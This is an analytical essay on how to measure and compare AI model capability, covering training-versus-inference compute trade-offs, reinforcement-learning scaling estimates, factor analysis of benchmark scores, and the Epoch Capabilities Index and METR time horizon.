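The larger model in the study was about 14 times the size of the small one. At that ratio, if a model processes as many tokens over its lifetime in use as it did in pretraining, the small model can use 53 times as much inference for the same total compute. That multiple falls to 18 if the model processes ten times as many tokens in use as in pretraining, and rises to 404 if it processes a tenth as many. The study found that extra inference generally beat the larger model when lifetime inference was light and the questions were easy or moderately difficult.

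The plain sum is the right measure of how much compute a developer uses in total. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* also adds training and inference compute when it compares the output of whole fleets of models, and notes that one can be traded for the other only over a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) counts training and repeated sampling in one budget, and finds that the best use of that budget is to train a model on more text than is optimal under the usual rules. But two developers with the same total can end up with models of quite different ability, so the sum can't be used as a measure of ability.

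### A little reasoning training

Pretraining and reinforcement learning both happen before anyone uses the model, and estimates of training compute usually add the two unweighted. Epoch AI argues that this became misleading with OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1. A version of o1 scored 77 percent on GPQA Diamond, compared with 48 percent for GPT-4o, its likely starting point. On a set of hard competition maths problems, the score rose from 50 to 95 percent. Epoch AI's best guess is that the reasoning training took less than 10 percent of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, and that using that compute for more pretraining would have made almost no difference. This is consistent with the 2020 scaling law, whose exponent of 0.05 implies that 10 percent more compute lowers the loss by about half a percent.

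The compute-equivalent gain expresses the improvement in terms of pretraining compute. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* fitted a curve of benchmark scores against pretraining compute and used it to estimate that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much pretraining compute to match o1 on GPQA Diamond. If the reasoning training used a tenth as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining and gave the same improvement as adding eight times GPT-4o's pretraining compute, each FLOP of reasoning training was worth about 80 pretraining FLOP.

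That figure overstates the effect of the training, because o1 also thinks for longer before it answers. Comparisons of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its extended thinking on and off suggest that training and longer thinking contribute about threefold each to a ninefold gain. On that split, a FLOP of reasoning training improved performance as much as about 20 FLOP of pretraining. It added almost nothing on the roughly 10 percent of benchmarks where reasoning models did no better, such as identifying where a photograph was taken. These numbers are rough, and OpenAI has never confirmed which model o1 was built from, but no plausible correction would make the rate similar for competition maths and for locating photographs.

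### Ord's estimate

In *How well does reinforcement learning scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that reinforcement learning compute must increase 10,000-fold to give the same improvement as a 100-fold increase in inference compute. By the same rule, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute gives about the same improvement as a threefold increase in inference compute.

Ord read this off two charts that OpenAI published when it announced o1. Both plot accuracy on AIME, an American maths competition, against compute on a logarithmic axis that covers about a factor of 100. Accuracy rises from about 20 to 80 percent across the inference chart but only from about 33 to 66 percent across the reinforcement learning chart, so the same gain takes about twice as many orders of magnitude of reinforcement learning. The rule also fits a chart for OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3,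 where accuracy rises from about 26 to 88 percent over four orders of magnitude of reinforcement learning. Ord also found that o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3, which had about ten times as much reinforcement learning.

This is compatible with Epoch AI's comparison. When a score rises by a fixed amount for each tenfold increase in compute, the early increases take very little compute. Raising reinforcement learning from 0.01 to 10 percent of pretraining compute takes three tenfold steps and adds about a tenth to total training compute. Three more such steps would take it to 100 times the pretraining compute. So reinforcement learning can improve the score a lot per FLOP at the start and still scale badly, and the average gain per FLOP over the first 10 percent is a poor guide to the gain from the next 10 percent.

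Ord then estimates that a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which took about 100 times the pretraining compute, would take a million times the reinforcement learning compute. This assumes that increasing training compute 100 times is equivalent to increasing inference compute 1,000 times. At Jones's rate, where 10 times the training compute is equivalent to 15 times the inference compute, the 1,000 would be only 225, and the million would fall to about 50,000. Because the estimate chains exchange rates together, a roughly fourfold difference in one becomes a twentyfold difference in the result.

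### What later measurements add

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure is thin. OpenAI's charts have few points and no numbers on the compute axis. Slopes also vary with the method, and in published experiments at much smaller scale, one reinforcement learning recipe improved more than twice as fast as another. Doubling the slope in Ord's comparison would cut the 10,000 to 100, and a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute would then have the same effect as a tenfold increase in inference compute.

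The slope also changes as training goes on. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits the results to an S-curve:

gain = maximum gain / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, C_mid is the amount that produces half of the maximum gain, and B is the steepness of the curve. When B is 1, increasing C from a hundredth to a tenth of C_mid adds 8 percent of the maximum gain. The next two tenfold increases add 41 percent each, and the one after that adds 8 percent. An exchange rate measured in the middle of such a curve would be wrong by a factor of five at either end.

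Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) has since described scores that kept rising in proportion to the logarithm of training over thousands of steps, and Meta reports the same pattern for its Muse Spark model. These results make an early ceiling less likely, but they don't compare reinforcement learning with inference, so they can't confirm or correct Ord's factor of two.

The most informative study is of chess. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, pretrained small language models on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before moving, and then trained them on puzzles with reinforcement learning. From 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning they derived a joint law:

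score = f(pretraining loss) + g × log₁₀(RL compute / reference compute)

The slope g is the gain from a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning (RL), and it was larger for models that had seen more pretraining text. Each kind of training therefore makes the other more valuable, and a weighted sum cannot express this. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share of the budget for RL rose from 5 to 32 percent as the budget grew. A language model with a billion parameters showed a similar pattern in maths. These models are tiny by current standards, but the result is what one would expect, since a model that never solves a puzzle gets no reward to learn from.

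The value of reinforcement learning also depended on how Shen and colleagues scored the puzzles. Reinforcement learning clearly raised a model's chance of solving a puzzle in one attempt. With 16 attempts, it helped the larger models little, and more pretraining was often a better use of the compute.

### Describing a model by a curve

If a model's score depends on the resources used for inference, the natural way to describe the model is with a curve. In a July 2026 note, METR writes the score as a function s(x), where x is the amount of money, tokens or time used. The height of the flat part is an adequate summary if the curve soon flattens, but if it keeps rising, a score has to be reported with the x at which it was measured.

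Suppose model A scores 40 percent on a budget of one dollar per task and gains 10 points with each tenfold increase in that budget. Model B scores 20 percent at one dollar per task and gains 20 points with each tenfold increase.

| Spending per task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 40 | 20 |
| $10 | 50 | 40 |
| $100 | 60 | 60 |
| $1,000 | 70 | 80 |
| $10,000 | 80 | 100 |

A is better than B on budgets below $100 and worse on budgets above it. A single number for each model cannot express this, because it would rank the two the same way at every budget. Measuring the numbers more carefully or converting them into FLOP would not help. One could average over budgets, but the ranking would then depend on how each budget was weighted, as it did with the coding and science tests.

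More training compute can make a model better when it has one attempt at a problem but worse when it has many and someone can check the answers. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two open models on 48,000 maths problems with reinforcement learning and let them make up to 1,024 attempts at each test problem. Most often, the trained model did better than the original with one attempt and worse with 1,024, so their success curves crossed. Training had reduced the variety of the model's approaches. For one of the models, the average number of distinct approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. But on a planning task that the original rarely solved, training raised the success rate from 3.8 to 9.9 percent with one attempt, and from 34 to 51 percent with 1,024.

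### New reach or better use of tokens

One number could still be enough if, for example, each new model needed only a tenth of the tokens its predecessor used to reach any given score. A single multiplier would then relate the two models.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested whether progress looks like this. The team, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, compared 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026, though not every model took every test. The seven benchmarks covered programming, maths, medicine, general expert knowledge and hacking. Models could use between 5 and 100 million tokens per attempt, depending on the benchmark, and made five independent attempts at each task under each set of conditions.

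The value of extra tokens varied greatly between benchmarks. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on average. On Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert knowledge across many fields, going from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added about as much. On SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark, nearly doubling an already high limit added 0.3 points. A hard medical benchmark gained just as little from a limit more than 600 times the usual one.

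Part of the value of inference compute came from the test's rules, which let models submit more than one answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, the extra submissions added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, but 9 points when it wasn't. How much training compute a given amount of inference compute can replace therefore depends on whether the model gets this feedback.

McFadyen and colleagues then split the progress between generations into three parts: how many tasks a model could solve in at least two attempts (its reach), how many tokens it used on those tasks, and how reliably it solved them. Six benchmarks had enough tasks for this. Reach grew on all six, and the estimated gains were larger for harder tasks on four of them, clearly so on three. Reliability improved on five. Newer models used significantly fewer tokens on only four, which did not include FrontierMath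 or Humanity's Last Exam. This comparison could miss a gain in efficiency because newer models also solve harder tasks, which may take more tokens, but the pattern was much the same on the tasks that every model could solve.

Newer models thus improved mainly by solving tasks that older ones did not solve within the same limits. An older model might solve some of these tasks with a larger budget. But on FrontierMath, the two oldest models had mostly stopped improving before they reached the limit, while the newer ones generally had not, although the sample had only 12 problems. If an old model's score levels off below a new model's score, no amount of extra inference compute will make them equal, and the exchange rate is infinite.

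### When one total is fair

Training compute can fairly be added up if developers split it in similar proportions, because each part then grows with the total. The splits were roughly similar when pretraining took 90 to 99 percent of the compute. They diverged with reasoning models, as compute for reasoning training grew about tenfold every three to five months and pretraining compute grew only four- or fivefold a year. They could become similar again. In the chess experiments, the best share for reinforcement learning rose only from about 20 to 28 percent between models of 50 million and 680 million parameters. Two models of the same generation with close to the best split might therefore be compared by total training compute without much error, but comparing either with GPT-4o this way would still be a mistake.

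Inference compute can be left out when every model gets the same budget and its score has stopped rising by that point, as on the medical benchmark. It can be included as a multiplier, as in Jones's product, when the models' curves have the same shape and their scores are well short of perfect. Neither condition holds for hard tasks on which scores are still rising, so an accurate summary gives the score together with its cost, such as 70 percent at $1,000 a task.

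## How many dimensions AI ability has

Two models with the same budget can still score differently on every test, and developers now report results from dozens of tests. Psychologists have studied for over a century whether people's scores on many tests reflect a single ability. Researchers have recently begun to apply the psychologists' main tool, factor analysis, to AI models.

### Extracting a general factor

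The raw material is a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. Here is an invented one, with scores in percent:

| Model | Coding | Maths | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| B | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| C | 60 | 40 | 70 |
| D | 80 | 80 | 60 |

A correlation of 1 means the scores on two tests lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relation. Here the correlation is 0.89 between coding and maths, 0.80 between coding and knowledge, and 0.54 between maths and knowledge. All three are positive, so a model that does well on one test tends to do well on the others.

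The next step is to rescale each test's scores to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, which gives the three tests a total variance of 3. A program then finds the weighted sum of the three scores that varies most from model to model, using weights whose squares add up to 1. This sum is the first principal component. In the example, the weights are 0.63 for coding, 0.57 for maths and 0.54 for knowledge, and the sum has a variance of 2.50, or 83 percent of the total. A second component, in which maths and knowledge have weights of opposite sign, accounts for another 16 percent of the total.

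The first component ranks the models D, C, B, A. It doesn't show that B is better than C at maths or that C is better than D on knowledge.

If every pair of tests has the same correlation r, the first component's share of the variance for k tests is

share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

The first principal component explains 33 percent of the variance in three uncorrelated tests and 10 percent in ten, so this share means little without the number of tests. With five tests whose pairwise correlations are all 0.8, it explains 84 percent.

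Factor analysis proper differs from this because it first sets aside the variance in each test that no other test shares, such as variance from luck or odd formatting, and divides up only the rest. The two methods usually give similar results, but their percentages are not strictly comparable. To decide how many factors are real, researchers often run a parallel analysis, which keeps only the factors larger than those random data would produce.

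The psychologist Charles Spearman found in 1904 that people's scores on very different mental tests are positively correlated, and he proposed a single general intelligence, g, to explain this. The first component of human test scores typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variance, as Krakauer notes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026).

### From three factors to one

The first factor analysis of language models, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), found three factors: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. It used the scores of 29 models on HELM, a broad collection of language tasks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) reports that comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling, and that the average correlation between two tasks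 was 0.56. The three factors could therefore share a general factor above them, which is how many psychologists arrange human abilities. The 2023 study also had a small sample, and its three-factor model fell short of the usual standards of fit.

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) covered many more models. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 open models from a public leaderboard and kept 591 after removing near-duplicates. They expected the 12 tests to group into categories from a theory of human abilities, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but that grouping did not fit the data acceptably. The data instead fit a general factor that accounted for about 66 percent of the variance, plus a smaller factor for reading, writing and subject knowledge. Ilić and Gignac suggested that the general factor might reflect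 achievement, or what the models have learned, more than an ability to work out new things.

The connection to compute comes from Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They collected the scores of 77 models on eight benchmarks. The models came from 21 families, a family being a set of models that one developer trained in much the same way at different sizes, such as Meta's Llama-2. The first component accounted for nearly 80 percent of the variance and the first three for about 97 percent. Within each family, a model's score on the first component followed the logarithm of its training compute, C:

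component score ≈ θ × log C + ν

The slope θ and the starting level ν differ between families. The fits explained more than 90 percent of the variation within a family. However, a family often has only three to five models, and a straight line easily fits so few points.

Ruan and colleagues also expressed ability as effective compute, with Llama-2 as the reference. Scores on the three components predicted how stronger models would do on new tasks much better than actual training FLOP did. But they fitted the components' weights separately for each task, so a model has no single Llama-2 equivalent. On a programming task, a model specialized for coding might match a Llama-2 model trained with 10²³ FLOP, while on a reading task it might match one trained with 10²² FLOP.

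### A factor that may have weakened

Newer models still show a strong general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, which accounted for 75 percent of the variance and correlated with every benchmark at more than 0.76. The researchers attribute the strong factor partly to a fault in the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing.

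Krakauer studied how the factor changes over time. The data cover 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 and 14 benchmarks, but more than half of the scores are missing. Only 19 models had results on all five core tests, which cover general knowledge, school maths, competition maths, coding and graduate-level science. Among those models, the first component accounted for 90 percent of the variance.

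The share was 92 percent among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77 percent among seven released in the following six months. According to Krakauer, the share fell because companies, which had all been training larger models of the same kind, began to specialise with mixture-of-experts designs, coding models and tool use.

That may be right, but the correlations could also have fallen because scores moved closer to the maximum. The average score on these tests rose from 59 to 80 percent between the two periods. When models score near the maximum, the real differences between their scores shrink while the random ones remain, so correlations fall even if the models are no more specialised than before. Seven models in each group are too few to distinguish between the two explanations.

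Krakauer also reports a drop to 64 percent on four of the tests after September 2024, when reasoning models arrived, but this figure comes from only four models. In Krakauer's simulations with seven models, shuffled scores reached 64 percent about one time in twenty, and they would reach it more often with four.

A parallel analysis found no second factor in the core tests, but it could hardly have found one. The five tests have a total variance of 5, and the first component accounted for 4.50. That left 0.50 for all the other components, and the second would have had to exceed about 1.48 to count as a factor.

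Krakauer argues that models trade some abilities off against others, because most correlations between test scores turn negative once the general factor is removed. The average correlation was −0.24, but subtracting a model's overall level forces its remaining strengths and weaknesses to balance. Five equally weighted tests would have an average correlation of −0.25 even if only noise were left. The individual pairs are more informative than the average, because competition maths and graduate science were still positively correlated (0.59), while school maths and graduate science were strongly negatively correlated (−0.80). There is probably a second dimension, but it accounts for only about 7 percent of the variance.

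### Models of the same size or date

A general factor might mostly reflect newer and larger models being better at everything. To test whether release date explains the factor, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each test's scores over time and analysed how far each model lay above or below it. The first component's share fell from 90 to 77 percent and all the correlations stayed positive, so release date explains some of the factor but not most of it. This doesn't rule out compute as the explanation, because models released in the same month can differ greatly in compute.

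Kearns did the same for size, with far more data. Kearns used the scores of 4,395 open models, from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters, on 19 kinds of puzzle, such as spotting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. For each kind of puzzle, Kearns fitted an S-shaped curve of score against the logarithm of the number of parameters, then correlated the variation that the curves didn't explain. The average correlation between puzzles fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 62 to 49 percent.

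On this measure, most of the general factor remains among models of equal size. Kearns nevertheless concludes from a second analysis that the factor is best explained as a stand-in for size. An ordinary factor analysis gave one dominant factor with 72 percent of the shared variance. Kearns then built a statistical model that included size and corrected the scores for their S-shaped relation to ability. In that model, the dominant factor split into three factors, with 41, 36 and 14 percent.

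Kearns also ran the analysis with the S-curve correction but without size, and got 41, 37 and 14 percent. The correction therefore split the factor, and including size made almost no difference. All three factors also rise with model size, so they can hardly be independent of each other. One appears mainly in the largest models and covers puzzles with many steps. A single ability could produce much the same pattern if some puzzles were easy and others hard, because small models' scores on the hard ones would mostly reflect guessing.

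Neither study compares models of equal compute. Size alone explained about a quarter of the variation in Ilić and Gignac's general factor and nearly half of the variation in Kearns's dominant factor. But two models of the same size can differ tenfold in training FLOP, depending on how much text their developers used, so some of the factor that remained after Kearns controlled for size probably reflects compute. Many models on the leaderboard are also fine-tuned versions of a few originals, and a good original raises the scores of all its fine-tuned versions on every test.

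Better data and better algorithms could account for much of the rest, since they also tend to raise many scores at once. Supporters of effective compute would count these as multipliers on compute and say that the general factor is effective compute. That is more than a definition only if improvements from different sources raise the same test scores in the same proportions. Ruan and colleagues' data, which include model families trained mainly on code, suggest that this holds for the first component but less well for the others.

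### Why scores move together

A common explanation of the general factor in human intelligence is that people share a design. Nearly everyone has working vision, memory and language, built from the same kinds of cells, so a difference in how well those cells work would affect almost every mental task. Intelligence scores also correlate with simple reaction speed, which fits this explanation.

AI systems have no common design. A chess engine, a self-driving car and a language model can't take one another's tests, so it makes little sense to ask which has the most general ability. But most language models are transformers that learned to predict similar text, and they differ enormously in how much computation went into them. For these models, compute could play the role that the quality of brain cells plays in people. This would explain why a general factor appears among language models, but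 it gives no reason to expect one across all AI systems.

Tests can also correlate without such a common cause. Godfrey Thomson argued against Spearman in 1916 that each test draws on many separate abilities, and that different tests draw on some of the same ones. Suppose there are 100 independent skills, and each test uses 70 of them at random. Two tests then share 49 skills on average, so their correlation averages 49/70, or 0.7. With 12 such tests, the first component would account for about 73 percent of the variance, more than Ilić and Gignac found. It would measure roughly how many skills a model has, even though no single ability caused the correlations.

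Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies a similar distinction to developers, describing two worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and developers do all of it because customers want every ability.

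Epoch AI ran a principal component analysis on the data behind its Capabilities Index. The first component accounted for only about half the variance, and the second was barely large enough to distinguish from noise. Models that scored high on the second component were good at using computers and working through long tasks, but relatively poor at vision and the hardest maths. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models from Anthropic, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

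Anthropic had concentrated on coding and on models that act on their own, but this did not bring an equal advantage in advanced maths. Epoch AI regards this as weak evidence for the contingent world, which seems about right. The result also needs some caution because Epoch AI estimated many missing scores from those of the most similar models. If Claude models resemble one another, this would make them look even more alike.

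In the deep world, more effective compute improves even abilities that nobody is working on. In the contingent world, a single index rises just as smoothly, but only while developers keep paying for data and training in every area. If they neglected an ability, it would fall behind, and a forecaster would not see this in an index that leaves that ability out.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, conclude that evaluators should drop the idea of a hidden intelligence and measure how broadly a model performs. They define generality as a model's expected score over a distribution of tasks. This definition avoids the argument over what the factor represents, but someone has to choose the distribution, which determines how much coding counts relative to science.

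### Choosing the tests and the models

The choice of tests can create an apparent general factor where there is none. Suppose models have two unrelated abilities, and tests of the same ability correlate at 0.8. With five tests of each ability, the first two components each explain 42 percent of the variance. If the same models take eight tests of one ability and two of the other, the first component explains 66 percent and the second only 18 percent.

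Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, points out that no set of questions, however large, can be proved to represent all of intelligence, because intelligence can be shown in endlessly many situations. Burnell and colleagues found three factors, while Ilić and Gignac found one. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes this conflict partly to tests that cover too little. Psychologists took decades to find tests that covered most of human intelligence.

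Unusual tests sometimes fall outside the factor. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models a picture version of Raven's matrices, puzzles that involve completing a pattern of shapes. Scores had almost no correlation (0.09) with the models' average on eleven standard benchmarks. But among the six models that also had results on ARC-AGI-2, another set of visual puzzles, scores on the two tests correlated at 0.87. The samples are tiny, but we would expect this pattern if ten mostly text-based benchmarks did not measure a separate visual ability.

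*AGC-Bench* (2026) scored 83 models in six creative domains and found that one factor accounted for 81.5 percent of the variance. The factor remained when the researchers controlled for fluid reasoning, which might mean that creativity is a second general dimension. But controlling for one kind of reasoning doesn't remove the effects of a model's size, date or training data, so the creative factor and the usual general factor could still be largely the same.

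The number of factors also depends on the rule for counting them. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks, including long-document comprehension, social and ethical judgement, and graduate-level reasoning. They kept adding factors until together these explained 85 percent of the variance. Haznitrama and colleagues' single factor explained 75 percent, so they would have needed at least one more under that rule. Maimon and colleagues also assumed that the eight skills were uncorrelated, which tends to spread any general factor across all of them. Models' scores on the eight skills may still help someone choose between them, since two models with almost the same user rating (1322 and 1316) had quite different strengths.

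The choice of models matters just as much. Suppose each test score is the sum of general ability, with a variance of 4, and an independent part specific to that test, with a variance of 1. Any two tests then correlate at 0.8. If we include only models from the middle of the range, whose general ability has half the standard deviation, its variance falls to 1 and the correlation to 0.5. With five tests, the first principal component's share of the variance drops from 84 to 60 percent, although the tests and the nature of the ability are unchanged.

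Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* page gives a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks and 0.68 between benchmarks from different fields. Epoch AI also warns that wide ranges of release date and compute raise such correlations. Some of the underlying results span models from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank Claude Opus 4.5 above GPT-2.

This is also why the first component's larger share in AI, 75 or 90 percent compared with 40 to 60 percent in people, doesn't show that machine ability is more unified than human ability. Psychologists usually compare people of similar age. If they tested everyone from three to eighteen together, vocabulary, arithmetic and running speed would all rise with age, and the first component would be far larger. Samples of AI models that span several years are more like that mixed group. A single score is a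 good guide to the difference between models several generations apart, but a much poorer guide to the difference between two leading models released in the same month, because their differences on particular tests can matter as much as the difference in overall level.

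## Building one capability score and relating it to compute

Factor analysis works best when every model has a score on every benchmark, which almost never happens. Developers stop running a benchmark once their models score near 100 percent on it, and older models would score zero on the harder benchmarks that replace it. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts models and benchmarks on one scale even when most of the scores are missing. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) explain the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and use it to relate ability to training compute.

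### From benchmark scores to one number

The method gives each model m a single number, its capability C_m. (C stood for compute in earlier formulas; here compute is F.) Each benchmark b gets two numbers, a difficulty D_b and a slope a_b. Together they predict the model's score:

expected score = logistic(a_b × (C_m − D_b)), where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

The logistic function is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 percent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. Well above that point the curve flattens, so even a much better model scores hardly any higher. The slope is steep if a benchmark's questions are all about equally hard, because a small increase in capability then takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them.

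To get from a score back to a capability, we run the formula in reverse:

C_m − D_b = ln(score / (1 − score)) / a_b

Suppose model A scores 88 percent and model B scores 27 percent on a benchmark with a slope of 1. Then A is ln(0.88 / 0.12) ≈ 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty. The same formula gives ln(0.27 / 0.73) ≈ −1 for B, or 1 unit below it, so the models are 3 units apart. With a slope of 2, the same scores would put them 1.5 units apart.

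Models that take several benchmarks link those benchmarks. Suppose A also scores 50 percent on a harder benchmark, again with a slope of 1, so that benchmark's difficulty equals A's capability. If a third model scores 73 percent on it, that model is 1 unit above A and therefore 4 units above B, even though it never took the same test as B.

Nobody knows the slopes and difficulties in advance, so a program estimates them together with the capabilities. It starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them to minimize the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on large values. Ho and colleagues fitted 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four fifths of the model-benchmark pairs had no score.

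The scale's zero and unit have to be chosen because the scores don't determine them. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues gave one benchmark, a test of common sense called WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. For the public index, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as Celsius used the freezing and boiling points of water to set his scale. One unit in the paper equals 24 or 29 index points, depending on which of two releases of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is set at 130. The index has no true zero, so these scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15 percent more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

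The index now combines 41 benchmarks, by Epoch AI's count, and a model needs scores on at least four of them to be included. In the paper's data, the fitted curves accounted for 86 percent of the variation in scores. The curves fit less well where developers had specialised. Claude models, for example, were again stronger on code and weaker on images than their overall level would predict.

### Index points as multiples of compute

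To bring in compute, Ho and colleagues assume that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, as long as the training recipe stays the same:

C_m = k × ln(F_m) + b

The slope k is the capability gained each time compute grows by a factor of e, about 2.7. The intercept b reflects the quality of the method, since a better method yields a more capable model from the same compute. A capability gain of ΔC is equivalent to multiplying compute by e^(ΔC / k).

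Estimating k requires models that differ in compute but not in method. Ho and colleagues had enough data for only three families, all from Meta, with four models in each. The slopes they found differ by less than a factor of two, but k sits in an exponent, so the compute multiples differ far more:

| Family used for the slope | k | 10 index points | GPT-4 to GPT-5 | Yearly gain from better methods |
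|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 8× | 340× | 5× (2 to 10) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 6× | 190× | 4× (1 to 10) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 22× | 6,300× | 20× (7 to 50) |
| Average | 0.168 | 9× | 520× | 6× |

The ten-point column assumes 27 index points per unit. For the last column, Ho and colleagues calculated b for each leading model and measured how fast it rose. Using the average slope, b rose by about 0.30 a year, and e^(0.30 / 0.168) is about 6. The ranges in brackets are 95 percent confidence intervals for that rise. They exclude the error in the slope, which is probably large with four models per family.

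Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 slope but found no good reason to exclude it. Their other methods don't narrow the range much. Using all models with known compute gives a k of 0.22 and a yearly gain of about threefold, but this attributes some of the gains from better methods to compute, because newer models have both more compute and better methods. A regression on compute and release date gives a 20-fold yearly gain. Comparing individual models of similar capability gives yearly gains from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold. The 2024 estimate from scaling laws, which Anson Ho also led, was about threefold.

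The capability of the leading models rose by 0.55 index points a year, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 0.67. At the average slope, this equals 26-fold annual growth in effective compute, compared with the tenfold Leopold Aschenbrenner assumed. The estimate ranges from 16-fold to 98-fold depending on which model family's slope is used. A forecaster can avoid this uncertainty by measuring both the pace of progress and the remaining distance in index points. If the distance is in FLOP, as in estimates of the compute a human brain would need, the forecaster has to use the slope, k, to convert between the two.

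All this assumes that better methods raise b and leave k alone. If they raise k, the equivalent increase in compute depends on scale. Suppose an old recipe has a slope of 0.15 and a new one 0.20, and the two give equal results at 10²² FLOP. The old recipe would need 4.6 times as much compute to match the new one at 10²⁴ FLOP, and 22 times as much to match it at 10²⁶ FLOP. Gaining one point on the capability index would take a 790-fold increase in compute under the old recipe and a 150-fold increase under the new one, so a one-point gain would no longer correspond to a single multiple of compute. Ho and colleagues say they have too little data to test whether better methods change k.

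### How much the curve decides

Epoch AI describes the index as linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. That would make it an interval scale. But Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that its intervals come from the modelling assumptions and not from anything measured.

The logistic curve is one such assumption. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, going from 50 to 59 percent is a gain of 0.36 units, while going from 90 to 99 percent is a gain of 2.4. If capability instead rose in proportion to the score until it reached 100 percent, the two gains would be equal. Ho and colleagues tried this straight-line version, which predicted scores about as well as the logistic one. We therefore can't tell from the data whether the second gain is really more than six times the first.

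Lewis thinks this choice matters little for the broad trend. Index values correlate at about 0.97 with the models' rank order, so a chart of ranks looks much the same. But ranks are a poor measure of progress. A company that released a hundred small upgrades instead of one large one would push the top rank up by a hundred places, even if its final model were no better.

The benchmarks' slopes pose a harder problem. If AI capability were levelling off while each new benchmark separated models within a narrower range than the last, benchmark scores would keep climbing as before. The joint fit can detect this because it estimates the slopes, but only if every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, shifted or stretched. If the curves can differ in shape, the capability scores still rank the models but no longer determine the distances between them.

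Ho and colleagues ran into an example of this. When they added older models to the data, the gap from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was about 0.6 units and the gap from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 1.0, although many people had found the first jump more impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the second jump feel smaller, or that the data on older models are too sparse. Lewis's explanation is that nothing in the method makes equal intervals equally impressive.

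A stricter design could give all benchmarks the same slope, so that each extra unit of capability would multiply the odds of a right answer by the same factor on every question. The score would then be an interval scale for answering benchmark questions, but it would not establish how answering them relates to being good at mathematics or programming.

Lewis points out that effective compute has the same limitation, since ten times the effective compute need not make a model ten times as capable. One could still call two gains in capability equal whenever they require the same multiple of compute. This would at least tie the unit to something measurable, and if the same gain required the same multiple in every model family, that would be a good reason to adopt the unit. But the slopes range from 0.12 to 0.20, which suggests that the multiple differs between families.

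Lewis sees some hope in comparing AI with the history of temperature measurement. Mercury and alcohol thermometers give slightly different readings, and scientists needed a theory of heat before they could say which intervals were right. He thinks scaling laws and effective compute might contribute to such a theory for AI. But mercury and alcohol both expand in nearly straight lines, whereas measures of AI differ even in the general shape of progress they show.

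### From scores to hours

The most popular rival to the index is the time horizon, which METR introduced in 2025. METR timed people with relevant skills on a set of mostly software tasks, ran AI models on the same tasks, and fitted a curve to each model's results:

chance of success = logistic(a × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a task takes a person, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it has a 50 percent chance of success. The formula is the same as the ECI's, with log t as the difficulty and log h as the capability. But METR measures difficulty directly, by timing people, instead of inferring it from the models' scores.

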